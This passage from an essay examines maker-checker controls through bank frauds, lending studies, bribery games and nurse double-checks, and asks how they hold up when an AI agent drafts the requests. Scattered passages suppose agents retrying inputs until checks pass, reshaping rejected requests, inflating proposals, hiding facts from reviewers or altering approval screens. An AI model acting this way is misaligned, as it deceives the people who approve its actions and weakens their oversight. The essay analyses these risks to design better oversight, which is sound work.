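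Anderson favors splitting a task among several people partly because each person then knows only part of it. At Société Générale, splitting the work also limited what the checkers knew. Kerviel varied his fictitious trades so that he seldom had to deal with the same people, and each team saw only some of the oddities.

The 74 alerts arrived over about nineteen months, while trading volumes were doubling and the support team was short of staff, so it would be unfair to treat each one as an obvious chance to catch him. If the systems often recorded honest trades wrongly, an alert was also weak evidence of fraud.

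#### The alert he could not delete

The discovery depended on a record that Kerviel could not change. At the end of 2007 he had eight fictitious forwards, which are agreements to trade at a later date. The counterparty was a subsidiary of the bank, so the trades did not show up as a risk. In early January he changed the counterparty to an outside firm, and on January 7 the risk system showed an exposure to that firm so large that staff suspected an error.

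The next day a member of the support team asked Kerviel to explain. He replied that "this materializes the give up of puts made late" and promised to rebook the trades. She later admitted she had not understood him. He canceled the trades on January 9, the exposure disappeared, and the risk team closed the matter.

But on January 8, before he canceled the eight trades, the back office had sent a copy of the data to the accounting department, which used it to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold. On January 15 that calculation, which still included the trades, came out about €3 billion too high.

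Several departments now questioned him, and he nearly talked his way out again. He falsely claimed that one accounting team had approved the way he recorded the trades, and a colleague passed this on to others as a likely explanation. Another department confirmed that the paperwork was in order, though it was forged. At a meeting on January 17, having learned why the outside firm was causing trouble, he said the real counterparty was a different firm. The next day he produced a forged email as proof.

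The managers who took over the case called that firm on Saturday, January 19, and learned that the trades were fictitious. By then Kerviel had spent most of the month building a €49 billion bet on rising stock markets. The bank lost €6.4 billion when it sold the position, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the profits he had hidden in 2007.

The managers could have made the same call on January 8. It would have taken a few minutes and, if the trades had turned out to be real, led to an awkward conversation.

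Two things complicate this account. A trading assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades and sometimes passed Kerviel's explanations on to other departments. The assistant was supposed to be a first check on the trader, so some of the false answers seemed to come from an independent source. The inspectors saw signs of collusion but could not question the assistant, and left the matter to the courts. The report is also the bank's own, and it clears Kerviel's superiors of knowing about the hidden positions, though Kerviel has always maintained that they knew.

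An agent could easily repeat his methods without planning a fraud. It can answer each question at once in confident language, or withdraw an action that attracts attention and propose a slightly different one. Checkers would therefore need to see withdrawn requests as well as refused ones, and a query should stay open until someone confirms the agent's explanation with another source.

### Punjab National Bank: when the second person wants it to pass

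A truthful request does not help if the checker is part of the scheme. Prosecutors say this happened at Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-controlled banks. The bank issued letters of undertaking, which are guarantees to repay a foreign bank that lends to a customer.

*GOI v. Nirav Modi* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2022), a ruling on India's request to extradite the jeweler Nirav Modi, summarizes bank managers' statements about the proper procedure for guarantees. The head of the branch had to approve each guarantee. A customer without a sufficient credit limit had to deposit 110% of the amount in cash. Staff then notified the foreign bank over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions. They also had to enter the guarantee by hand in the bank's own accounting system, because the two systems were not connected.

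Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager at the bank's Brady House branch in Mumbai, allegedly sent the SWIFT messages and left out the accounting entries. The bank's investigators found 1,208 unrecorded guarantees issued for Modi's group between 2011 and 2017. The firms had no credit limit and had not put up the required cash. New guarantees paid off old ones, so the foreign banks got their money back for years and had no reason to complain.

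Several accounts describe how the requirement for a second person failed:

- For one set of ten guarantees, issued to companies belonging to Modi's uncle, prosecutors said that a junior official was both maker and verifier and Shetty was the authorizer, according to The Hindu's *Choksi firms caused over ₹130-cr. loss in 2017*. Three roles had shrunk to two people, and investigators accused both of them.
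- Court documents cited in Astro Awani's *Eyes wide shut* describe passwords that let Shetty, and sometimes a more junior official, both send messages and review them.
- Shetty reportedly told investigators that he had obtained a high-level SWIFT password without permission and shared it with employees and directors of Modi's company, according to Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018). If so, the customer could have approved its own guarantees.

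The foreign banks received genuine SWIFT messages from Punjab National Bank and lent against them. The messages gave no sign that one person had filled both roles. The guarantees were not recorded in Punjab National Bank's accounting system, so its other staff had no entry there to question.

Other controls should have caught the scheme. Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018) carries a Reuters account of the bank's 162-page internal report, which attributes failings to 54 officials, from clerks to heads of regional offices. The branch was supposed to compare its SWIFT messages with the accounting system every day, and the investigators thought this step alone would have exposed the fraud at the start. The regional office received only two of the twelve monthly reports due from the branch in 2017 but still certified that the branch was following the rules.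 Inspectors visited ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported no problems.

Shetty should have needed a superior's approval for anything above 2.5 million rupees, but somebody had given him unlimited powers. The loss on the last 150 guarantees averaged more than 170 times that limit. NIST suggests rotating staff, and the bank had a rule that no officer could stay in one office for more than three years. Shetty stayed at Brady House for seven years, and nobody carried out the three orders to transfer him.

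His retirement in May 2017 partly did what rotation should have done. In January 2018 Modi's firms asked for new guarantees, and an assistant general manager insisted on a full cash deposit. He then learned that eight earlier guarantees were about to fall due and that the branch had no accounting entry or documents for them. The firms could not repay the old loans without new guarantees, and the bank went to the police.

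Even so, rotation might not have been enough. A manager who was still at the branch after Shetty left is also accused of conspiracy. One employee recalled the manager saying that Modi had asked him to carry on as before.

Much of this remains unproven. The English judge decided only that there was enough evidence for a trial. He rejected the defense's argument that the bank had knowingly offered Modi's firms an open credit facility, partly because nobody had recorded the guarantees. Modi and his uncle have denied wrongdoing, and Shetty's lawyer said his client was not guilty. Modi had still not been extradited in July 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nirav Modi Extradition on Hold Until Legal Proceedings Conclude* (2026).

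Shared passwords are a danger even when nobody is dishonest. If an accounts manager gives an agent her login so that it can look up a payment, and the same login can approve payments, the firm no longer has dual control, even though its records will still show two users.

### Bybit: a false screen and valid signatures

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept some of its customers' money in a multi-signature wallet, which releases funds only after several people approve the transaction with their own digital keys. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, thieves stole $1.46 billion from the wallet on February 21, 2025, and major news outlets called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever.

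Bybit's signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how their screens showed what looked like a legitimate transaction with the right destination. The transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The attackers, whom investigators linked to North Korea, had tampered with an outside supplier's software that displayed transactions to the signers. The security firm Sygnia found that the attackers had apparently taken over the computer of one of the supplier's developers, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. They altered the display only for Bybit, so the supplier's other customers had no reason to raise an alarm.

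No approver stopped the transfer, and Bybit discovered the theft only after the money had left. Adding signers would not have helped if they had all used the same software.

Unlike the staff at Société Générale, Bybit's signers had no odd figure or strange explanation to follow up. They could have detected the fraud only by checking the transaction outside the supplier's software, for example on a separate device that decoded the destination and what the transaction would do. Such a device also has to show the result in a form people can understand, because few signers could recognize a theft from a long string of code.

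The theft shows a limit of effect binding, which means making an approval valid only for the exact action shown to the approver. A digital signature is valid only for the transaction that a person signed, so nobody can later change the amount or the destination. But it cannot guarantee that the person signed the transaction they saw. Feezan Hameed's victims at Lloyds had a similar problem with their genuine codes.

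The Bybit case also shows a limit of system-generated requests. Bybit's signers were reading a software-generated screen, not a colleague's summary. Such a screen is safer than an agent's description only if neither the agent nor anyone who has taken control of it can alter the software. An agent with permission to change the approval page's code, or to install programs on the manager's computer, could mislead her as Bybit's signers were misled.

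### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases can't show how often dual control works, because an error that the control catches seldom leads to an inquiry. Citibank's error, for example, would not have reached court if the checker had filled in the two empty fields.

Suppose two banks each suffer ten large losses from approved payments. At one, approvers received 1,000 bad requests and refused 990, a catch rate of 99%. At the other, they received 20 and refused ten, a catch rate of 50%. Both banks would produce ten inquiry reports, and a reader could not tell from them which bank had the higher catch rate.

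The reports also can't be used to estimate how common each cause is, because the mix of causes in published cases depends heavily on which failures are visible. Courts and journalists hear about huge sums, disputed ownership and possible crimes. A checker who misreads a field and sends a supplier €900 too much will probably fix it by email. Collusion may go undiscovered for years, as it allegedly did in Mumbai, while an $81 trillion credit attracts attention within hours.

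Hindsight also distorts the individual stories. An inspector who knows that a trade was fictitious can look back for every question asked about it, whereas the people who asked them had to pick them out from the day's other problems.

The cases can show that a kind of failure is possible, and sometimes which piece of evidence would have prevented it. Estimating how often approvers catch bad requests would require a count of the requests they refused and those they should have refused but did not. Banks rarely publish even part of this. The Financial Times obtained an internal Citigroup figure of ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before. A near miss here is a wrong amount that the bank processed but recovered, so the figure excludes every bad payment that a checker refused at the start.

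## Fraud surveys and lending records: collusion and requests shaped to pass

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about frauds people commit against their own employers. These surveys provide figures on collusion that inquiries into single cases cannot. Banks' lending systems cover a narrower kind of misconduct, but they also record honest cases, so researchers can compare requests that someone reworked until they passed with requests that passed at once.

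### Collusion in about half of the reported frauds

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. In 49% of them, at least two people took part.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection | Median loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
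| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Groups stole more, but they did not last longer before someone caught them. They took the money faster.

The survey defines collusion much more broadly than a maker and checker working together. The accomplices were other employees in 48% of collusion cases, vendors in 29% and customers in 11%. A purchasing clerk who splits a kickback with a supplier counts as colluding even if the clerk's checker was honest and noticed nothing. On these figures, roughly a quarter of all the frauds involved collusion between colleagues. ACFE does not report how many of those colleagues approved each other's work, which is what prosecutors allege happened at Punjab National Bank.

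ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The finding that half of these cases involved collusion therefore can't be generalized to all workplace frauds.

Asking examiners for their largest case overrepresents collusion, because collusive frauds tend to be larger. Suppose only 13% of investigated frauds are collusive, each examiner has investigated five, and a collusive fraud is always larger than a solo one. About half of the examiners will then have at least one collusive case, so they will report a collusive case as their largest. The real distortion is probably smaller, since some people steal a great deal alone. But 29% of the examiners had investigated more than twenty cases in two years, so their largest case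 came from an even bigger pool.

Undetected frauds may bias the survey in the opposite direction, because two people who cover for each other could be harder to catch. The survey can't show the net effect of these errors and, like the bank inquiries, it gives no catch rate. Laboratory bribery games are better for this because the experimenters observe every pair, including the honest ones.

#### Missing controls and overridden ones

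ACFE asked the examiners which weakness contributed most to each fraud. They named a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%.

None of these categories isolates rubber-stamping. If a manager signed a hundred forms without reading them, one examiner might classify that as a lack of management review and another as "lack of competent personnel in oversight roles", which accounts for 7%. The survey therefore cannot show how often approvers signed requests without examining them.

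It does show that fraud can happen despite management review, which 71% of the organizations had in some form at the time. Those organizations had a median loss of $84,000 and found the fraud after 10 months, compared with $186,000 and 18 months at organizations without a review.

That is weaker evidence for reviews than it looks, because organizations that have codes of conduct and reviews probably differ from the others in many ways. In the same list, organizations with a code of conduct lost half as much as those without one, and it is hard to believe that a code of conduct halves theft. The survey is also biased against reviews. It includes only organizations that were victims of fraud, so a review that prevented fraud altogether would not be counted.

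The figures on detection matter more for a firm about to replace a clerk with an agent. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and an agent that replaces several colleagues leaves fewer people to notice something odd and mention it. Vendors, who supplied another 11% of the tips, would still complain about an unpaid invoice.

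Only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment. The most common methods were creating false paper documents (39%) and altering real ones (33%). A checker who opens the supporting documents may therefore be reading documents that the maker forged or altered.

### Re-entering a borrower until the software accepts

Banks have tried to avoid this problem by taking opinion out of lending. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a large European bank that decided on consumer loans using only hard information, meaning facts such as income, debts and repayment history. A loan officer typed in the data, and software calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The software rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off, and the officer could not overrule it.

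The officer was in effect the maker and the software the checker, but the officer could change the data and request a new rating as often as she liked.

She had good reason to, because officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary based on the volume and terms of their loans, regardless of whether borrowers repaid. The bank ranked officers against each other at least weekly. It did not check each loan's paperwork before paying out, only random samples later.

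The bank's official records kept only the final attempt for each application, but one risk-management system archived every attempt, and the officers generally didn't know this. Berg and colleagues used this archive to recover 442,255 attempts for 242,011 applications made between May 2008 and June 2010.

In one application from May 2009, a customer who earned €1,900 a month and had debts of €23,000 asked for €4,000. The software gave a rating of 12, one notch too low to pass. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an acceptable 11. She then seems to have had second thoughts, because she rejected the application herself and entered debts of €19,000. That version failed, so she changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

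#### How the researchers told manipulation from correction

An officer who looks again at a rejected application may find a real error, such as a typo. The researchers had two ways to distinguish such errors from manipulation.

The bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 on January 1, 2009, in response to the financial crisis, but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Applications that first scored 12, which now failed, received 0.83 more attempts on average than before. Those that first scored 15 or worse, which were now further from passing, mostly received fewer. If officers had only been fixing typing errors, moving the cut-off should not have changed the number of attempts.

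The researchers also followed the loans for a year. A borrower whose rating was honestly corrected to 11 should be as likely to repay as any other borrower rated 11. The table compares loans that just met the cut-off.

| Final rating | Defaults after one or two attempts | Defaults after more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14, the worst accepted in 2008 | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| 11, the worst accepted from 2009 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

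The difference almost disappeared two notches above the cut-off, where officers had no need to push. Loans also defaulted more often when the attempts came in quick succession, and when the officer had reduced the customer's recorded debts or costs. An officer would have needed a document to prove extra income or assets, but could remove a debt by leaving it out.

Together, these findings are strong evidence of manipulation, though some of it may not have been conscious lying. An officer who rechecks only the rejected applications, and stops as soon as one passes, will find the typing errors that hurt her customers and miss the ones that helped them. Every correction she makes could be accurate, and the accepted loans would still be worse than their ratings indicate.

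Berg and colleagues report in the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), that manipulation was widespread among officers and that those with weak sales manipulated more toward the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

#### What an agent would need in order to do the same

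Part of this behavior depends on pay. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a bank that moved some of its loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Those officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and default rates rose by 28%. An AI agent earns no bonus, so there is no reason to expect the year-end rush.

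Retrying until something passes requires only a goal, a repeatable check and the freedom to change the inputs. The loan records measure people, so it is an inference that agents would do the same. Suppose the printing firm's payment software rejects a transfer because the payee's name doesn't match the account. An agent told to pay the invoice might try a shorter version of the name, then the name on the email, and stop when the software accepts one. An engineer would probably see this as ordinary error handling. The accounts manager would receive a request with a matching name and no sign that two other names had failed.

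The checker should see failed attempts at automated checks, as well as refused and withdrawn requests. A reviewer would have learned more from a line such as "debts changed from €23,000 to €10,000 after rejection" than from the final rating. The bank already had this information but had rarely used it. The number of attempts is a warning rather than proof, since close to nine in ten of the loans that took more than two attempts to reach the cut-off had not defaulted after a year.

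### How a second approver changes the proposal

Software with a fixed cut-off can't become suspicious. A human approver can, and makers know it.

*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) tested the four-eyes principle on 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. A loan officer answered seven questions about the client's management and prospects, and software combined the answers with the client's accounts into a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The loan officer could override the rating if she gave a reason. Under the banks' rules, 77% of the ratings then needed a credit officer's approval, and the loan officer could predict which ones.

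Brown and colleagues found that loan officers proposed higher ratings when somebody else had to approve them. Credit officers expected this and lowered some of the ratings. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that credit officers were least able to observe, and so least likely to correct. Overall, the second approval did not make the ratings more informative.

A check can end up only cancelling out the inflation in the requests it reviews. Suppose every loan officer raises clients' ratings by one notch and every credit officer lowers them by one. The final ratings are right, but the bank has paid two people to produce them. If an honest officer joins and adds nothing, her clients' ratings end up one notch too low, so she soon learns to inflate them too. A colleague who adds two notches where nobody can verify them ends up with ratings one notch too high.

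Some of the difference may reflect the banks rather than the approval rule, because three of them required approval for more than 90% of ratings and two for almost none. Only one bank had a substantial share of ratings both with and without required approval. Brown and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from mortgage lending, where involving risk managers did reduce credit risk. They point out that loan officers have more discretion with small businesses and may know more that isn't written down. On that reading, a second approver helps much less when the case rests on the maker's impressions than when there is something to verify.

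Agents might learn to inflate their proposals too, though the Swiss data can't show that any do. It seems harder for an approver to discount an agent's proposals the way the credit officers discounted their colleagues'. A credit officer knows that her colleagues' pay depends on lending and can learn over the years how much to discount each one's proposals. An accounts manager who has worked with an agent for three weeks doesn't have that experience.

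#### The written case for a loan

Approvers usually read prose as well as ratings. NCUA's *Financial Analysis and Credit Approval Document*, guidance from the US regulator of credit unions, calls for a stand-alone document that presents the analysis to whoever approves the loan. This document is the lending equivalent of an agent-written request.

In *Can soft information survive organizational distance?*, Cerchiello, Filomeni and colleagues analyzed loan officers' comments on 550 applications from companies to the Italian branches of a large European bank. They scored the wording as positive or negative and found that it was related to the bank's decision and to how quickly the bank reached it. Managers at a greater organizational distance from the loan officer were less able to use this kind of subtle information.

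The comments also strongly predicted which companies would default, so the managers had good reason to pay attention to them, and this result does not prove that approvers fall for friendly wording. The officers had visited the companies, they could not change a comment after submitting it, and a misleading one could damage their careers. They also had sales targets, and the study could not account for how those affected what they wrote.

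S&P Global (2026) advertises a tool that automatically writes first drafts of credit memos for lenders. A manager who has learned to notice when a colleague sounds hesitant can't rely on that skill with such a draft, because its tone may reflect the template more than anyone's opinion of the borrower. The tone could still persuade her even when it is no longer evidence of what a colleague thinks.

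### Reporting bad news before a successor finds it

The makers at one bank became more candid without a change in who approved their work. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized companies in Argentina. Each loan officer recommended how much to lend to a company, then rated the company every month from 1 (safest) to 5. A downgrade could make her earlier recommendation look bad, so she had a reason to delay it.

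The bank's policy recommended that no officer handle the same company for more than three years, so an officer could anticipate a handover. The researchers compared her ratings with the ratings other banks gave the same company in Argentina's public credit registry, which let them separate changes in her reporting from changes in the company.

During the first two years, officers' ratings grew more optimistic and predicted defaults less well. By the end of the second year, once the researchers controlled for other banks' ratings, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1. At the end of the third year, when a handover was close, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default, so the officers had presumably known more than they reported earlier.

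The change also appeared in relationships that the bank did not reassign that year, so it came from the prospect of a successor and not from the successor's work. A second, computer-generated rating that did not use the officer's judgment showed no such pattern.

Officers reported problems because staying quiet could hurt their careers more. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. If she kept quiet and her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. A successor who reported bad news within six months was not harmed, since nobody could blame her for the loan. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not change their reporting.

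However, *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found that mandatory rotation hurt loan officers' performance when information about borrowers was hard to verify. The bank could not tell whether to blame the old officer or the new one, so officers put in less effort. The Argentine bank, by contrast, could compare each rating with other banks' ratings and with later defaults.

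#### Whether a firm can rotate an agent

A firm can replace one agent with another in minutes, but that reproduces only part of what happened in Argentina. The new agent can read the old records and might find what the first one left out, but it has to be a different model rather than another copy of the first. It also needs the original documents, because if it has only the first agent's summaries, it will miss whatever they omit.

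But the officers began writing better reports before any successor arrived, because they expected one and had something to lose. An agent has no portfolio of companies that could shrink, and many agents keep no memory from one task to the next. Developers could try to imitate the threat in training by penalizing an agent whenever a later review uncovers a fact the agent withheld. It is unclear how well this would work, because the agent would learn to be candid only about facts that reviews tend to uncover, and might learn to hide the others better.

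A firm can still rotate its human checkers, which might keep them from approving out of habit. It can also re-examine a random sample of old payments, but it should choose carefully what the reviewer looks at. The bank in Berg's study audited random samples of its loan files. The auditors could compare the stated income with a salary certificate, but a debt that an officer had left out might leave no paper in the file.

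## Experiments on pairs of people: bribery, reduced effort and independent checks

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can run the same task with one person and with two, which they can't do with fraud surveys or lending records. Economists have done this with bribery games, and psychologists and hospital researchers have done it with checking tasks and planted errors.

### A bribery game with one official or two

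Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people in Munich play a game about bribery, though the instructions never used the word. In each round, a briber has 12 units of experimental money, worth 5 cents each, and can send any part of it to an official. The experimenter triples whatever he sends. If the official rejects the money, she keeps only the amount he sent and the rest goes to the public. If she accepts, she keeps the full tripled amount and decides whether to do the briber a favor, which gives him 16 units, costs her 4 and costs the public 24. The public was four other participants in most sessions and a donation to Doctors Without Borders in the rest.

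Suppose the briber sends 5 units, and the official has 12 of her own. If she accepts and does the favor, both end up with 23. If she takes the money and does nothing, she has 27, he has 7, and the public loses only 4, so a selfish official would cheat him in the last round. He would foresee this and send nothing, which leaves her no reason to do favors in the round before, and so on back to the start. Standard theory therefore predicts no bribes. In practice people do build up trust, and in this experiment the same players stayed together for ten rounds.

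To model dual control, Schikora replaced the single official with two, who first chose separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and they chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for one minute. If they never agreed, the choice that hurt the briber took effect, so either official could block any deal.

If the officials decided independently, adding the second could not increase corruption. Two officials who would each agree to a quarter of all deals would both agree to about 6% of them. If the second official agreed to every deal, the rate would stay at 25%.

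| Who decides | Corrupt deals that succeeded | Average bribe, out of 12 | Deals on which the officials first disagreed | Share of those that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 25% | 3.2 | | |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% | 3.6 | 32% | 73% |
| Two officials splitting the bribe and the cost | 42% | 4.2 | 39% | 53% |

Corruption nearly doubled in the version with full bribes. Each official had the same incentives as an official deciding alone, so the increase came from deciding together. Splitting the bribe, as real colleagues would have to, reduced corruption only slightly, partly because the bribers offered more.

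Much of the increase came from officials who dropped their objections. With full bribes, the officials first disagreed about the favor in 51 of 160 deals, and 37 of those deals went through anyway. If every objector had refused to give in, 24% of deals would have succeeded, about the same as with one official. That is still far above 6%, because partners often agreed from the start. They had dealt with the same briber in earlier rounds, so they probably had the same reasons to trust him.

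The chat messages suggest how the objectors lost. Only about one statement in eight mentioned the harm to other people. When somebody mentioned it, an argument for keeping the briber happy followed in the same chat more than three-quarters of the time, and 82% of those cases ended in a corrupt deal.

The result is less damning for banks because officials in the game decide on the favor after taking the money, and refusing earns them more in that round. An official who blocks the deal may therefore be greedy rather than honest. Pairs also seem to have been better at giving up immediate gains for later ones, since they rewarded large bribes more often than single officials did. A checker in a payments office normally gains nothing when a bad payment passes, so the 47% figure doesn't show how often such checkers collude. The two-official results also rest on only 28 pairs.

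I would put more weight on the objectors.

They held a veto that nobody could override, but most dropped it after hearing from a colleague. An approver is in a similar position when their agent answers each refusal with a new justification.

#### Other bribery games

Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, whether they were offering or receiving bribes. Their data file, *Converted data* (2015), covers 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai. German women, however, were less corrupt in groups than alone. In Germany all-female groups were the most honest and all-male groups the most corrupt, but in China mixed groups were more corrupt than all-female or all-male ones. These results give a firm little basis for a rule about whom to pair.

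Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, added a second person only on the briber's side. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

One possible explanation is that the two sides face different risks. A briber pays first and may get nothing back, so a cautious partner has a good argument for keeping the money, and a better one after an official has cheated them. An official decides after the money has been offered, and her partner can point to the prospect of another bribe. But Bühren and colleagues also studied groups of bribers and found more corruption, so this can't be the whole explanation. The rules for reaching a joint decision may also matter, such as whether one partner can block a bribe and whether the two can talk. The three experiments used different players and rules, so they can't settle which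 explanation is right.

### Two people watching the same machine

Honest pairs can also fall short through what Sagan called shirking. Psychologists call this social loafing and measure it by comparing people's effort on a shared task with their effort on the same task alone.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people, nearly all of them students, run a simulated chemical plant. They had to do sums, operate valves and supervise an automatic system by opening the raw data behind its diagnoses. Some worked alone. Others learned that a partner at the next workstation was supervising the same system, and that only the team's result would count.

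People working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average. People with a partner checked only 85 each, and the two partners together covered 125. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of that size. However, the pairs were ahead mainly in the first eight minutes, after which people working alone began to check more and those with partners slightly less.

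The automatic system never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured people's checking but not their detection of errors. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) added failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person.

Two partners can still catch more failures than one person working alone, even if each catches 25% fewer. If one person alone catches 60% of failures, two who each catch 45% will together catch about 70%, as long as their misses are independent. The benefit disappears only if one person alone would catch about 89% or more, or if both partners tend to miss the same failures.

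Another group in Cymek's experiments also worked in pairs but expected to hear afterward how well each person had done. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so this time the pair did better than one person. The expectation alone was enough to change how they worked, because the feedback came only after the experiment. The loan officers in Argentina also wrote more frankly before any successor had looked at their files.

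A firm could copy this by planting known bad requests among the real ones and telling each approver how many she caught. Recording her name beside each approval is weaker, because it doesn't show whether she looked at the request. Feedback on how quickly she clears the queue would make things worse. Feedback can only restore effort, so it won't help when the request leaves out a fact.

### Checking after someone reliable

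In the chemical plant, both partners worked at the same time, but in a payments office the checker comes second, often after a maker with a good record. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. Second inspectors who saw that their partner made almost no mistakes inspected less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone.

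*Lean back or lean in?* replaced the first inspector with a robot arm. The final analysis included 42 students, each of whom searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for 96 defects. They moved a small window across each blurred picture to bring parts of it into focus, which let the researchers record where they looked. One group worked alone. The other received boards that the robot had supposedly inspected first, with its findings marked in red. The researchers had actually placed the marks themselves, marking every defect in the first three-quarters of the task but leaving five unmarked in the last quarter.

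People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, compared with 3.3 for people following the robot. Both groups spent the same time on the pictures, uncovered nearly the same area (around 90% of each board) and said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that the group with the robot looked without really taking in what they saw. The evidence for a difference is modest, because the reported p-value of .029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give roughly .06.

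If the result holds up, a firm can't detect rubber-stamping from the time an approver spends on a page or how far she scrolls, because both measures would have looked fine here.

The robot and human together still did well. In the last quarter, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects and its human partners found about three more, for a total of 93% if they left the robot's correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80% of defects over the whole task. A second inspector who has become less attentive can still be worth having if she sees the board itself. If the robot had passed on only a written list of its findings, she could not have found any of the five defects it missed.

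### Reading an entry or typing it again

Both of those inspectors were reading someone else's work. A second person can instead redo the work without seeing the first result, and software can then compare the two. Researchers who type data from paper forms call this double entry. The alternative, visual checking, means comparing the typed values with the paper by eye.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, visual checking or single entry with no check. After training, each participant entered 30 sheets of data. Double entry was significantly more accurate than visual checking. The experiment compared methods, not one person with two people, so it shows the value of redoing the work, regardless of who does it.

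The advantage can be large. Suppose a typist gets one digit in 100 wrong. If a reader checks the work and overlooks a fifth of the errors, one digit in 500 stays wrong. If an equally careless second typist instead enters the same digits separately, an error survives only when both press the same wrong key. With nine wrong keys to choose from, that would happen about once in 90,000 digits. Real errors are less independent than this, because two people may both read a smudged 7 as a 1.

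*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015) notes that some studies found double entry faster than other methods and others found it slower.

Double entry also depends on what the second person copies from. Suppose the accounts manager has to type the supplier's account number herself, and software compares it with the number in the agent's tool call. The software will catch the mismatch if she copies the number from last month's bank statement, but if she uses Tuesday's email or the agent's summary, the numbers will match and the payment will go to the thief. Double entry would not have prevented Citibank's Revlon error either, because the checker would have left the same two fields empty.

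### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have argued about the same distinction for years. Many require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it. In an independent check, the second nurse uses the original order to work out what the patient should get, without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by holding up a syringe and saying "ten milligrams, yes?"

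When an agent writes the approval request, the approver's check is primed by design, because she reads the agent's answer before she sees any evidence, and sometimes she never sees the evidence.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study by Westbrook's team of a children's hospital where most required checks were primed, even though the rules forbade it. Observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses, and hospital policy required an independent check for nearly 70% of them. Nurses checked independently in 1% of those cases and shared information in 93%. The required checks had no measurable effect on the number or severity of errors.

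When the policy let nurses decide whether to double-check a dose, the doses they double-checked had fewer errors (29 per 100) than the doses they didn't (37 per 100). Nurses may have asked for a second check when something worried them, and then paid attention to it. The checks weren't assigned at random, so the double-checked doses may also have differed in other ways.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, found that nurses used primed checks to satisfy a rule requiring two signatures. Staff and time were short, and the medicines were familiar. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had not changed: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was probably correct nearly every time, but an accounts manager who reasoned the same way about a supplier's account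 number could miss a change to it.

A primed check can fail even when two people discuss the incorrect step. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had 29 chances to catch an earlier mistake at the double check, and all 29 mistakes reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had gone over the incorrect step together without noticing the mistake.

#### Randomized comparisons

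The older evidence on medicine checks is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found only 13 studies of widely varying quality, ten of them observational. A classic comparison cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The rate was 29% lower with two nurses, but the researchers doubted that a difference of less than one error per 1,000 mattered in practice.

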